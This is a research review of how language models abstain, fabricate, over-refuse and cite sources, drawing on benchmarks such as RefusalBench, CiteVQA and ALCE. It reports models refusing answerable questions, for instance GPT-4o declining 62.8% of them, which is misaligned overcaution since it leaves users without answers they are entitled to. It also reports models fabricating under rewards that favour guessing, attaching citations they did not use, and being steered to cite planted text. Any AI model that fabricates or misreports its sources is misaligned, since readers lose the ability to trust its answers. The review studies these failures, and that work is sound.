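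Two other versions of the rule use different point values but create the same incentive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, respectively. At any one threshold, all three versions rank models identically.

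Reporting each threshold separately is safer than averaging over several, because the ranking by average can depend on the scoring values. Over thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, A averages −6 points in the table above, worse than C. With the values 1 − t, 0 and −t, A averages +20, better than C, because high thresholds no longer carry large penalties.

In an experiment in the *Nature* paper, four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered 4,326 closed-book questions. The researchers then tried a precaution in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty. For the case with no penalty, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers had the model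 choose the better of its two answers instead.

### Objections and replies

No single threshold t suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They argue that the threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the prompt states it, because a good model can adjust to any stated threshold. But one model may not be able to adjust to them all. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an argument by Mohamadi and colleagues that a model of limited capacity cannot do its best at every penalty at once.

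The person who bears the consequences of a mistake is best placed to choose the confidence threshold t for a particular use. Suppose a correct answer saves a clerk five minutes and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to fix. One mistake then cancels the time saved by nine correct answers, so t should be 0.9.

Every score has a confidence threshold above which guessing raises the expected score, even if nobody chose one. For plain accuracy the threshold is 0, and for the net score it is 0.5. Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined Intelligence Index, in which, according to Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. With those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and a fifth wrong would raise its expected score with one more guess only if its confidence were above about 63%. The threshold varies with a model's results, and no model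 is told what it is.

Another objection is that a useless model can rank well. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero. They reply that this rarely matters in practice, because even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The top models' scores have also risen well above zero since then. Ravikumar wants every leaderboard to show the abstention rate and a measure of calibration next to the score, which would make a model that never answers immediately obvious. The ranking seems defensible, though, because if one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model.

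The score may also measure how a model reacts to the prompt's wording instead of how it judges its own confidence. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as t rose, but all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A test maker can check whether a model follows the threshold rule by asking the same questions at several values of t. If its confidence stays the same, a model that follows the rule will never decline a question at 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9.

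High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If 7 of the invented test's 100 unanswerable questions had answers after all, as in the SQuAD 2.0 sample, a perfect reader would answer those seven and lose points for each one. It would score 193 out of a possible 200 at t = 0.5, but only 137 at t = 0.9. The rule also ignores the size of an error, so "5 May 2021" loses as many points as an invented architect. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit when they call the three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

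For document-grounded tests, the most important objection to the rule is that it gives no credit for correct abstention. C gets 0 for both its 100 correct abstentions and its 200 false refusals. The *Nature* version doesn't fix this, because it gives t points for any abstention, including a false refusal. The problem is hard to avoid in a closed-book test, but it can be avoided in a document-grounded test, where the grader knows which questions have no answer.

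One reply is that the rule already rewards correct abstention indirectly, since a model that abstains avoids the penalty for fabricating. At t = 0.75, A loses 90 points for its 30 fabrications. A test maker who wants to reward correct abstention further could add a point for each one. At t = 0.5, A would then score 207 and B 218, so B would overtake A.

The extra point also raises the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its answer being right and 40% to the document giving no answer. With a penalty of 1, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for answering and now 0.4 for abstaining. In this simple case, answering has the higher expected score only when confidence is above two-thirds, so a prompt that still stated a 50% threshold would give the model the wrong threshold.

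## How instructions, training and reasoning change when models abstain

Developers can try to reduce fabrication by rewording a model's instructions, training it further or letting it reason for longer. Any of these changes may simply make the model abstain more often on all questions, including those the document answers. That would lower the fabrication rate but raise the false-refusal rate, which is how the invented Model B differs from Model A. A change that helped the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions would lower the fabrication rate without raising the false-refusal rate.

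### The instruction "Don't make it up"

*Not All Needles Are Found* tests the kind of warning that many companies put in their prompts. The researchers started with Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories about 2 million tokens long, and summarized parts of it to reach the length they needed. They inserted invented facts about the characters, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. Each quiz had 30 questions of three kinds, apparently ten of each. Extraction questions asked for an inserted fact, inference questions for something that followed from the facts, and faithfulness questions for something the text did not contain. A faithfulness score of 90% therefore means a fabrication rate of 10%.

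The standard prompt asked for an answer that the story stated or clearly implied. The stricter prompt added the "Not mentioned" reply for missing information, prohibited assumptions and any "inference beyond the text", and ended with "Don't make it up."

The researchers tested four models on the quizzes. In the main experiment, they put the inserted facts in a single paragraph and placed it at ten positions in texts of ten lengths. The table gives the scores at each model's maximum length, averaged over ten quizzes. The score before the arrow is for the standard prompt, and the score after it is for the stricter one.

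| Model | Length in tokens | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini fabricated 17 fewer answers per 100 unanswerable questions, but it also gave 17 fewer correct answers per 100 extraction questions and 20 fewer per 100 inference questions. With equal numbers of each kind of question, its total score fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. Gemini and Claude barely changed, and Deepseek became slightly more faithful with little loss of correct answers.

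The researchers call the lost answers a "safety tax" and warn that prompts meant to prevent hallucination suppress correct answers. Their results strongly support this warning for only one model, and mainly for very long texts. Averaged over the nine shorter lengths, the instruction raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness by about 16 points and lowered extraction by 5 and inference by 2. Most people asking about a shorter document would probably accept that trade-off.

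The full-length scores also rest on fewer independent tests than they seem to. A model answered all 30 questions of a quiz in one reply, so a single failure could spoil the whole quiz. This happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers scattered ten facts through a full-length text in nine patterns, with one quiz per pattern and prompt. When the facts clustered around the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini got 6 of 10 extraction questions and 6 of 10 inference questions right with the standard prompt. With the stricter prompt it got none right, while its faithfulness rose to 10 out of 10, presumably because it replied "Not mentioned" to every question. Much the same happened in another pattern, and these two quizzes account for 24 of the 39 correct answers lost with the stricter prompt across all nine patterns.

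Two collapsed quizzes out of ten could produce nearly all of the losses in the table. But they would add only about 5 points to faithfulness, so most of the 17-point gain must have come from quizzes in which the model was still answering. In a third pattern, ChatGPT-5-mini got every extraction and inference question wrong even with the standard prompt, so the instruction is not the only cause of these collapses. The paper supports its claims about scattered facts with a significance test that compares ten correct answers with ten wrong ones and gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The test treats the ten answers as independent, but it really compares one quiz with another.

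The instruction had reduced Deepseek's correct answers only slightly, but the result was worse when the facts were scattered. Across the nine patterns, Deepseek gave 11 fewer correct answers out of 180 with the instruction and 3 fewer fabrications out of 90. The loss of correct answers is much smaller than ChatGPT-5-mini's, but the drop in fabrications is still too small to justify it.

The two prompts differ in several ways. Only the stricter one offers a way to abstain, but models using the standard prompt still scored 73–86% on faithfulness, so they must often have said without being told to that something was missing. The ban on "inference beyond the text" may also have discouraged valid inferences, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because extraction scores fell nearly as much as inference scores. The researchers expect that softer wording would recover some correct answers and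 allow more fabrications, but did not test this. A prompt that added only the "Not mentioned" option would have been a useful third condition.

Using GPT-5-mini as the judge matters less. It is one of the tested models, but it compared answers with a key. It also graded ChatGPT-5-mini's answers under both prompts, so favouritism would not explain why that model's scores fell. A person regraded 60 answers and agreed with the judge on 59, although a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 9%.

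Other prompts have produced mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a long system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question) that described when to abstain and told the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, and nearly all of their abstentions were still correct. But Moon found that small changes in wording can have very large effects. A prompt that works for one model therefore needs retesting on the next, on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

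### When the document has a defect

A document can also be ambiguous or contradict itself. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect such defects and identify what is wrong. The researchers began with 100 questions each paired with a Wikipedia passage, and another 100 each paired with ten web passages, some of them irrelevant. Leading models had already answered these questions correctly, so any new mistakes should come from the changes the researchers made next.

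Four models followed 176 instructions to rewrite the questions or passages. The instructions introduce the same six problems as the earlier Harrow Street examples, from missing facts to requests for an opinion. Each problem has a low, medium and high intensity. The question is still answerable at low intensity, but a model should abstain at medium or high.

All four models had to approve a rewritten question before it entered the test. This left 1,600 questions with a single passage and 1,506 with several. One expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage questions and 88.3% of the others, so even a perfect model might lose several points because of faulty questions.

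The researchers tested more than 30 models and model versions. Each could answer or return a code naming the problem, and an abstention counted as correct only if the code was right. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%. With several passages, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%.

These figures make the models look worse at abstaining than they were. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the abstentions it should have made on single passages (another part of the paper implies 11.6%), but it gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its refusals. The wrong reason might not matter to a reader who only needs to know that the document does not settle the question, but it would matter to someone whose contract contains two different notice periods, because being told that the contract gives no notice period would hide the conflict.

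Models tended to use the "missing information" code as a catch-all. On single passages, they scored 76–98% when information really was missing. A model that gave this code for every question would have scored 100% on that category, so the high scores are weak evidence that models understood the problem. They did worst when the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as only two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. The best score in that category was 31.1%.

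Models that rarely answered questions they should have declined generally refused many answerable ones. On single passages, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.78. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of answerable questions. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused only 17.8%, but it answered 21.5% of the questions it should have declined. At these error rates, GPT-4o would make fewer of these mistakes overall than o4-mini only if more than about 72% of users' questions were unanswerable.

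Those false-refusal rates probably overstate what would happen with ordinary documents, because the questions counted as "answerable" had low-intensity defects. The same leading models had answered all the original questions correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models rarely abstain when they should answer, but their answerable questions had no deliberate defects and their prompts did not list reasons to refuse. Real documents contain small flaws, such as a date in an ambiguous format, so the low-intensity questions are still a useful test of how easily a minor flaw makes a model refuse.

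When given several passages, some models were much more likely to answer questions they should have refused. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of such questions. An irrelevant passage may contain something that looks like an answer, as the related passages did in the experiments by Joren and colleagues.

### Models checking their own questions

The approval step in *RefusalBench* also shows how models judge their own work. On single passages, models passed an average of 91.0% of the questions they had written themselves and 82.1% of those written by others. In the appendix's analysis, Amazon's Nova Pro passed all of its own questions, while the other models passed 84.4% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet judged its own questions more harshly than the other models did, passing 88.0% of them compared with 96.7%. The main text gives 75.7% and 97.3% for Claude, so the size of this gap is less certain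 than its direction.

Muhamed and colleagues interpret these gaps as bias for or against a model's own work. Some of the gap could instead come from how strict each model is in general, because the comparison sets one model's verdict on a question against other models' verdicts on the same question. With several passages, Nova Pro passed 98.5% of its own questions while the other models passed only 55.5% of them, but Nova Pro passed nearly every question, whoever wrote it. To isolate self-preference, the researchers would need to measure how much more lenient each model is with its own questions than with equally good questions from other models.

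Requiring all four models to approve each question protects against a lenient checker. It may also favour those four in the test, since the test includes only defects that they recognized when asked to look for them. The highest-scoring models on both sets, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were among the four, and Claude also graded the answers on the single-passage set. GPT-4o and Nova Pro also approved the questions but did not come first, so any advantage from doing so was probably not decisive.

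### What training does to abstention

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one of them labelled as better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, often in subjects such as mathematics where a program can check them.

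Preference training generally seems to improve refusal accuracy. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with and without it. Refusal accuracy was higher with preference training at every size, and 3.4 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter version. But accuracy was very low without preference training, and even the largest preference-trained version reached only 19.3%.

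Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, a set of open models built on Llama 3.1. Averaged over all their datasets, the larger version abstained on 49% of unanswerable questions as a base model, 57% after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 66% after reinforcement learning. The smaller version's rates at the same four points were 44%, 43%, 53% and 51%.

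Most of those datasets have no document to read. The pattern was different for questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, a group that includes SQuAD 2.0, QASPER and MuSiQue. For example, one SQuAD 2.0 question asks what the University of Chicago holds every February, but the passage lists events only for January, May and summer. Across the group, Tülu training made abstention worse than in the raw model, and the sharpest fall came during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training examples included too few questions of this kind. The group also contains mathematics problems with facts removed, so the size of the fall on documents alone is uncertain.

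If models fail to abstain because their training lacks examples of abstaining, developers could add some. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on TimeQA, a dataset of long texts and questions about particular dates. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

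The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with a method that started from worked solutions by OpenAI's o1 and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward worked as follows, apart from a small bonus for using the right format:

- A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point.
- An answer to an answerable question earned up to 1 point for word overlap with the reference answer and 1 more for matching it exactly.
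- An answer to an unanswerable question earned nothing, and neither did a false refusal.

After this training, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, matched the reference answer on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o scored 40.0% and 30.0% with the same texts but without this training, and o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model on both sets. Abstention improved only on the easier questions, by a reported 20% over supervised fine-tuning. On the harder questions, the model avoided abstaining and fabricated far more often.

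The reward itself discourages abstaining. Suppose the model has found the right answer if there is one, but assigns a probability *q* to the text having no answer. The expected reward is 2(1 − *q*) for answering and *q* for abstaining, so answering is better unless *q* is above two-thirds. A fabricated answer loses only the point that abstaining would have earned, whereas the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would lower the expected reward for guessing.

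The share of unanswerable questions in training also strongly affected how often the model abstained. With the original 12.4%, the model largely ignored abstention, and with 50% it ended up abstaining on everything. The reward could explain both outcomes. At 12.4%, always answering earns more than always abstaining if the model averages at least 0.14 out of 2 points on answerable questions. At 50%, it has to average more than 1 point, which a weak model may not manage early in training. A developer can't fix this just by choosing a percentage in between, because the balance also depends on how well the model reads.

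### Abstention on a different test

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to questions from SQuAD 2.0, of which 1,531 were unanswerable. The table shows results for the models trained on the easier TimeQA questions.

| Model and training | Correct abstentions out of 1,531 | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, no further training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
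| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Before training, the smaller model abstained so often that only 55% of its abstentions were correct. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions. The version trained on harder questions abstained correctly only once. The count may miss some abstentions that were worded differently, since it appears to include only the reply "No Answer", but the model had learned that exact reply during training.

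Supervised fine-tuning affected the two models differently. The smaller one abstained less often, both correctly and incorrectly. The larger one abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13%, but it also wrongly refused to answer 311 more questions. That is an improvement for anyone worried mainly about fabrication, and it complicates the paper's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning makes models overconfident. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention, but the researchers applied it only to very small models, so the same may not happen in larger ones. A developer who trains a model to abstain on one kind of document should test it on other kinds before relying on it.

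### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out steps before answering, and one might expect this to help them notice that a fact is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
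| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

The falls of 20 and 28 points average to the 24% the paper reports. This average covers all the datasets, including questions about the future and questions that depend on personal opinion. It is a reason to suspect that reasoning training harms abstention on documents, but it does not measure how much.

s1.1 answered a mathematics problem whose opening sentences had been removed. The question was how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the problem did not give the ladder's length or the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 metres to find one that fit the multiple-choice options, and chose option B without expressing any doubt in its final answer. A user who forgot to attach a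 document could get a similarly confident reply.

Part of the fall may come from how the experiment was run. The researchers limited how long the two models could reason, then added the words "Final Answer" to make them conclude. Those words encourage a definite answer, and the researchers did not add them for the ordinary models. The judge also received a label showing whether abstention was correct. This may have influenced its verdicts, although it received the label for both models in each pair.

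Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help them abstain. On mathematics and science questions with missing information, a larger reasoning budget improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent trend. It abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions in one science set at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

Muhamed and colleagues found that allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point on questions with supplied passages. This does not contradict the 24-point fall, because they tried it with only one model and varied how long it reasoned, not whether it had reasoning training. In their test with several passages, reasoning models had both the best refusal accuracy (DeepSeek-R1) and the worst among the leading models (o4-mini, at 26.2%), which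 a general rule that reasoning models abstain badly would not predict.

The studies disagree more clearly about the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning training discourages abstention because it rewards definite answers. In their Tülu experiment, however, reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average abstention by only one or two points. Zhou and colleagues rewarded correct abstention, but their model still stopped abstaining on SQuAD 2.0. Training details, such as which questions are used and how much reward an abstention earns relative to an answer, seem to matter more than whether the model reasons. Testing this on documents would require training the same model in several ways and measuring fabrications and false refusals each time.

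The prompts differed too. Every *RefusalBench* prompt gave the model a list of codes for refusing. The SQuAD 2.0 prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues print tells the model to use only the supplied context but does not mention abstaining. With their longer system prompt, which does mention it, both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstained more. Reasoning training may therefore leave a model able to abstain but less likely to do so unless the prompt suggests it.

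The reasoning contains more signs of doubt than the final answers. When the judge read both, it counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but also more on answerable ones, partly because s1.1 had learned to question its own work. A developer could use those doubts to flag answers for checking, but many of the flagged answers would be correct.

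## Measuring whether citations support the answer

Citations show readers where in the document to check an answer, so many systems add a passage or page number after each sentence. A citation can be wrong in several ways, and each needs its own test.

| Question about a citation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Does the cited passage exist? | Look it up |
| Does it support the claim? | Check whether the cited text entails the claim |
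| Is it the right place in the document? | Compare it with the place marked as evidence |
| Is it needed? | Remove it and see whether the claim loses its support |
| Did the model use it? | Change the passage and ask the model again |

When the document comes with the question, a program can easily check that a cited passage exists by looking up its number. On the open web, a model can invent a source. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that separates references to sources that don't exist (source errors) from claims that a real source doesn't support (content errors). On its research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of source errors from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had 6.4% source errors and 51.6% content errors. Finding a real source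 is therefore much easier than reporting it correctly, and supplying a document helps mainly with finding it.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual scores for support as part of ALCE, a benchmark that grades citations automatically. A system answers a question and cites 100-word passages after each sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by the passages they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

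Suppose a program splits the Harrow Street document into four passages. Passage A gives the opening date, B the Monday closing, C the 40 seats in the reading room and D the 15 seats in the children's room. A model then writes four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened on 4 May 2021. | A | Yes |
| It is closed on Mondays. | B | Yes |
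| Its two rooms seat 55 people. | C, D | Yes |
| Ana Ruiz designed it. | A | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations contribute, so precision is 80%.

To compute these scores, ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and has an entailment model judge whether they support it. A sentence without citations scores 0 for recall. A citation scores 0 for precision if its sentence lacks full support, or if the citation is irrelevant. ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant when both of these conditions hold:

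- The cited passage does not support the sentence by itself.
- The sentence's other citations still support it without that passage.

If the model had also cited B for the seating total, that citation would be irrelevant and precision would fall to four out of six, or 67%. If two passages each gave the opening date, citing both would count as relevant. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalize this duplication because writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

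The rule gives no credit when a sentence's citations support only part of it. If the model cited only C for the total of 55, the sentence would score 0 for recall and C would score 0 for precision, even though C supplies one of the two numbers. That one missing citation would lower overall recall and precision to 50%. Human raters could record partial support, which the entailment model cannot detect. The entailment model agreed with them less on precision (a kappa of 0.53) than on recall (0.70).

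Optimizing for the automatic score also makes it less reliable. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a sample of factual questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent gain probably came from choosing answers that the entailment model wrongly accepted.

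Citation scores should also be paired with a score for the answer itself, because a system that copies the beginning of the top search result and cites it will have almost perfect citation recall and precision, whether or not it answers the question.

### Finding the right place in a long document

A reader can quickly check a citation to a 100-word passage, but a citation to a whole 40-page report is little help. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages each. A model must answer each question and give the page and coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence.

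An automated pipeline wrote the questions and marked the evidence. It then masked one element at a time and had a strong model try to answer. If the model failed without an element, the pipeline labelled that element crucial. It discarded questions for which no single element was crucial.

A cited box matches the marked one if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. A response earns credit on the main score only if its answer and cited location are both right. The answer counts as right if an LLM judge rates it at least 4 out of 5. The location counts as right if the cited boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements, or if the judge gives at least 4 out of 5 for how well the cited evidence supports the answer.

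Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Answer score | Crucial elements matched | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0% | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 45.4% | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0% | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 85.9 | 7.7% | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answer score of all 20 models, but its joint score was 28 points lower. One question asked for the hourly rates of two roles if a contract ran for all its optional years. GPT-5.4 gave every rate correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but cited a different price table that listed $145. A reader who checked the citation would probably think the correct answer was wrong.

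The gap between the two scores doesn't measure the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the answer score is an average mark rescaled to 100 and includes partial credit that doesn't count towards the joint score. In the paper's breakdown of failures, wrong pages and wrong elements made up 34.8–51.7%, depending on the model, and badly drawn boxes made up 1–5%. The rest, roughly half, were answers that scored below 4. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a follow-up, reports a more direct measure, the share of correct answers that lack appropriate evidence.

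The judge also affects the score more than the strict scoring suggests. GPT-5.4 matched only 31% of the crucial elements, so it probably earned much of its score of 59 because the judge accepted evidence outside the marked boxes. Accepting that evidence is reasonable when a document states a fact twice, but it means the score partly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, not only whether it is in the marked location.

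Qwen3-VL 235B had the best joint score of any open model, at 22.5. Image resolution may explain part of its gap with Gemini. The open models received shrunken pages because of their smaller context windows, while Gemini received the original PDFs. Halving the number of pixels again cut Qwen3-VL's joint score to 11.8. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.6 Plus, a closed model, received full-resolution pages and did worse. It cited only about half the pages that held crucial evidence.

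Gemini may have had another advantage, since Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in collecting the evidence. Human experts rated that evidence 4.91 out of 5 on a sample of 200 questions, so it was generally good, but another Gemini model might still be more likely to choose the same elements.

### A larger test on single pages

In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection by adding evidence locations to existing question sets. It has 295,554 questions and answers, including 10,535 for testing. Each question is about a single page.

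They also masked elements to find the evidence, but they measured how likely a model found the known answer instead of having it answer again. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely. For each element on the page, the score was:

log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity with the full page)

An element of the document, such as a table, got a high score if hiding it made the answer much less likely. The researchers used the highest-scoring element as the evidence. They dropped questions whose best score was below 0.1, and generally also those whose top two scores were too close.

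They then checked the chosen elements with a second model, InternVL2.5 8B. Masking these elements made the answer less likely in 88.9% of cases, and the average drop was about four times as large as when they masked a random area of the same size. When they masked everything else instead, the answer was slightly more likely than with the full page. The chosen elements therefore usually contained what the model needed.

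| | CiteVQA | DocAttriBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,897 | 10,535 |
| Material | One or more long PDFs | One page |
| Evidence per question | 2.57 elements on average | Usually one element |
| Credit for location | Matching boxes or a judge's approval | Matching boxes only |
| Joint score, Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.3 | 25.4 |
| Joint score, Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.5 | 9.4 |

Models were poor at locating evidence, even on a single page. Before any extra training, the best model tested, Qwen3-VL 32B, answered about 64% of questions correctly, averaged over seven sets of questions, but got both the answer and the location right only 25.4% of the time. All the models were open, so the results don't show how GPT-5.4 or Gemini would do.

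De Grandis and colleagues also tested locating evidence separately from answering. When they gave Qwen3-VL 32B the correct answer and asked only for its location, its box score averaged 46.8 out of 100, compared with 44.2 when they gave it just the question. Knowing the answer helped only slightly, so most of the difficulty was in finding or marking the evidence.

Training on the collection raised the joint score of Qwen3-VL 8B from 9.4 to 37.0, while its answer accuracy stayed at about 59%. The model could already read the pages well enough to answer, and the training mostly taught it to mark the evidence. Some of the gain may come from learning how this dataset draws its boxes. A developer who needs only page or paragraph numbers might therefore see better results than these scores suggest.

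### Removing the cited passage

ALCE removes a passage from a sentence's list of citations and checks whether the remaining passages still support the sentence. This shows whether the reader needs the citation. To learn whether the model needed the passage to answer, a tester has to remove it from the model's input and ask the question again.

If removing passage A from the input also removes the Harrow Street library's opening date from the answer, the model depended on A for the date. If the date stays, it may have come from another passage or from the model's memory. Removing every passage that states the date would rule out another passage as the source.

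A passage can also affect an answer without being evidence for it. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports an example in which a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents labeled as evidence in the test. The ten retrieved documents were then removed one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example, and changed citations need not mean changed facts, but it shows why influence alone is a poor definition of evidence.

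### Citations attached afterwards

A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the model also relied on the passage. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

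Support scores can't show whether a citation records what the model used to write its answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a separate, smaller model replaced the citations in answers by Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model had not written the answers, so its citations could not record what Llama used, but they had an F1 score of 59.8 on the ALCE benchmark, compared with 59.7 for the originals.

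Adding citations after the answer was written worked badly in the original ALCE experiments. ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a search program then found the closest matching passage for each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages and cited them itself. Many of the answers written without passages were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

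Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether planting words in a document could change which source a model cited. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

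On three question sets based on Wikipedia, between 9.1% and 14.8% of the citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The rates were similar for three models that other developers had trained from the same base with rewards for correct answers. The experiment found no evidence that rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful, though it could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

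Khan and Bhuyan also show why such a test needs an unedited control. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79–90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere. All of the original answers had cited it too, so this rate alone is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

A moved citation shows that the model matched words when choosing its source. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. A citation that stays in place also doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage.

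Changing the fact itself gives better evidence of where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. Six small models did this for 1.2–15.7% of testable claims. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims that followed the passages.

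The rate depends on how strange the new date is. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of these answers may reflect reasonable distrust of an absurd date. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both dates and objected to the source. The main figures count these answers as following the passages. The test also can't show what the model relied on before the change, when its memory and the passages agreed.

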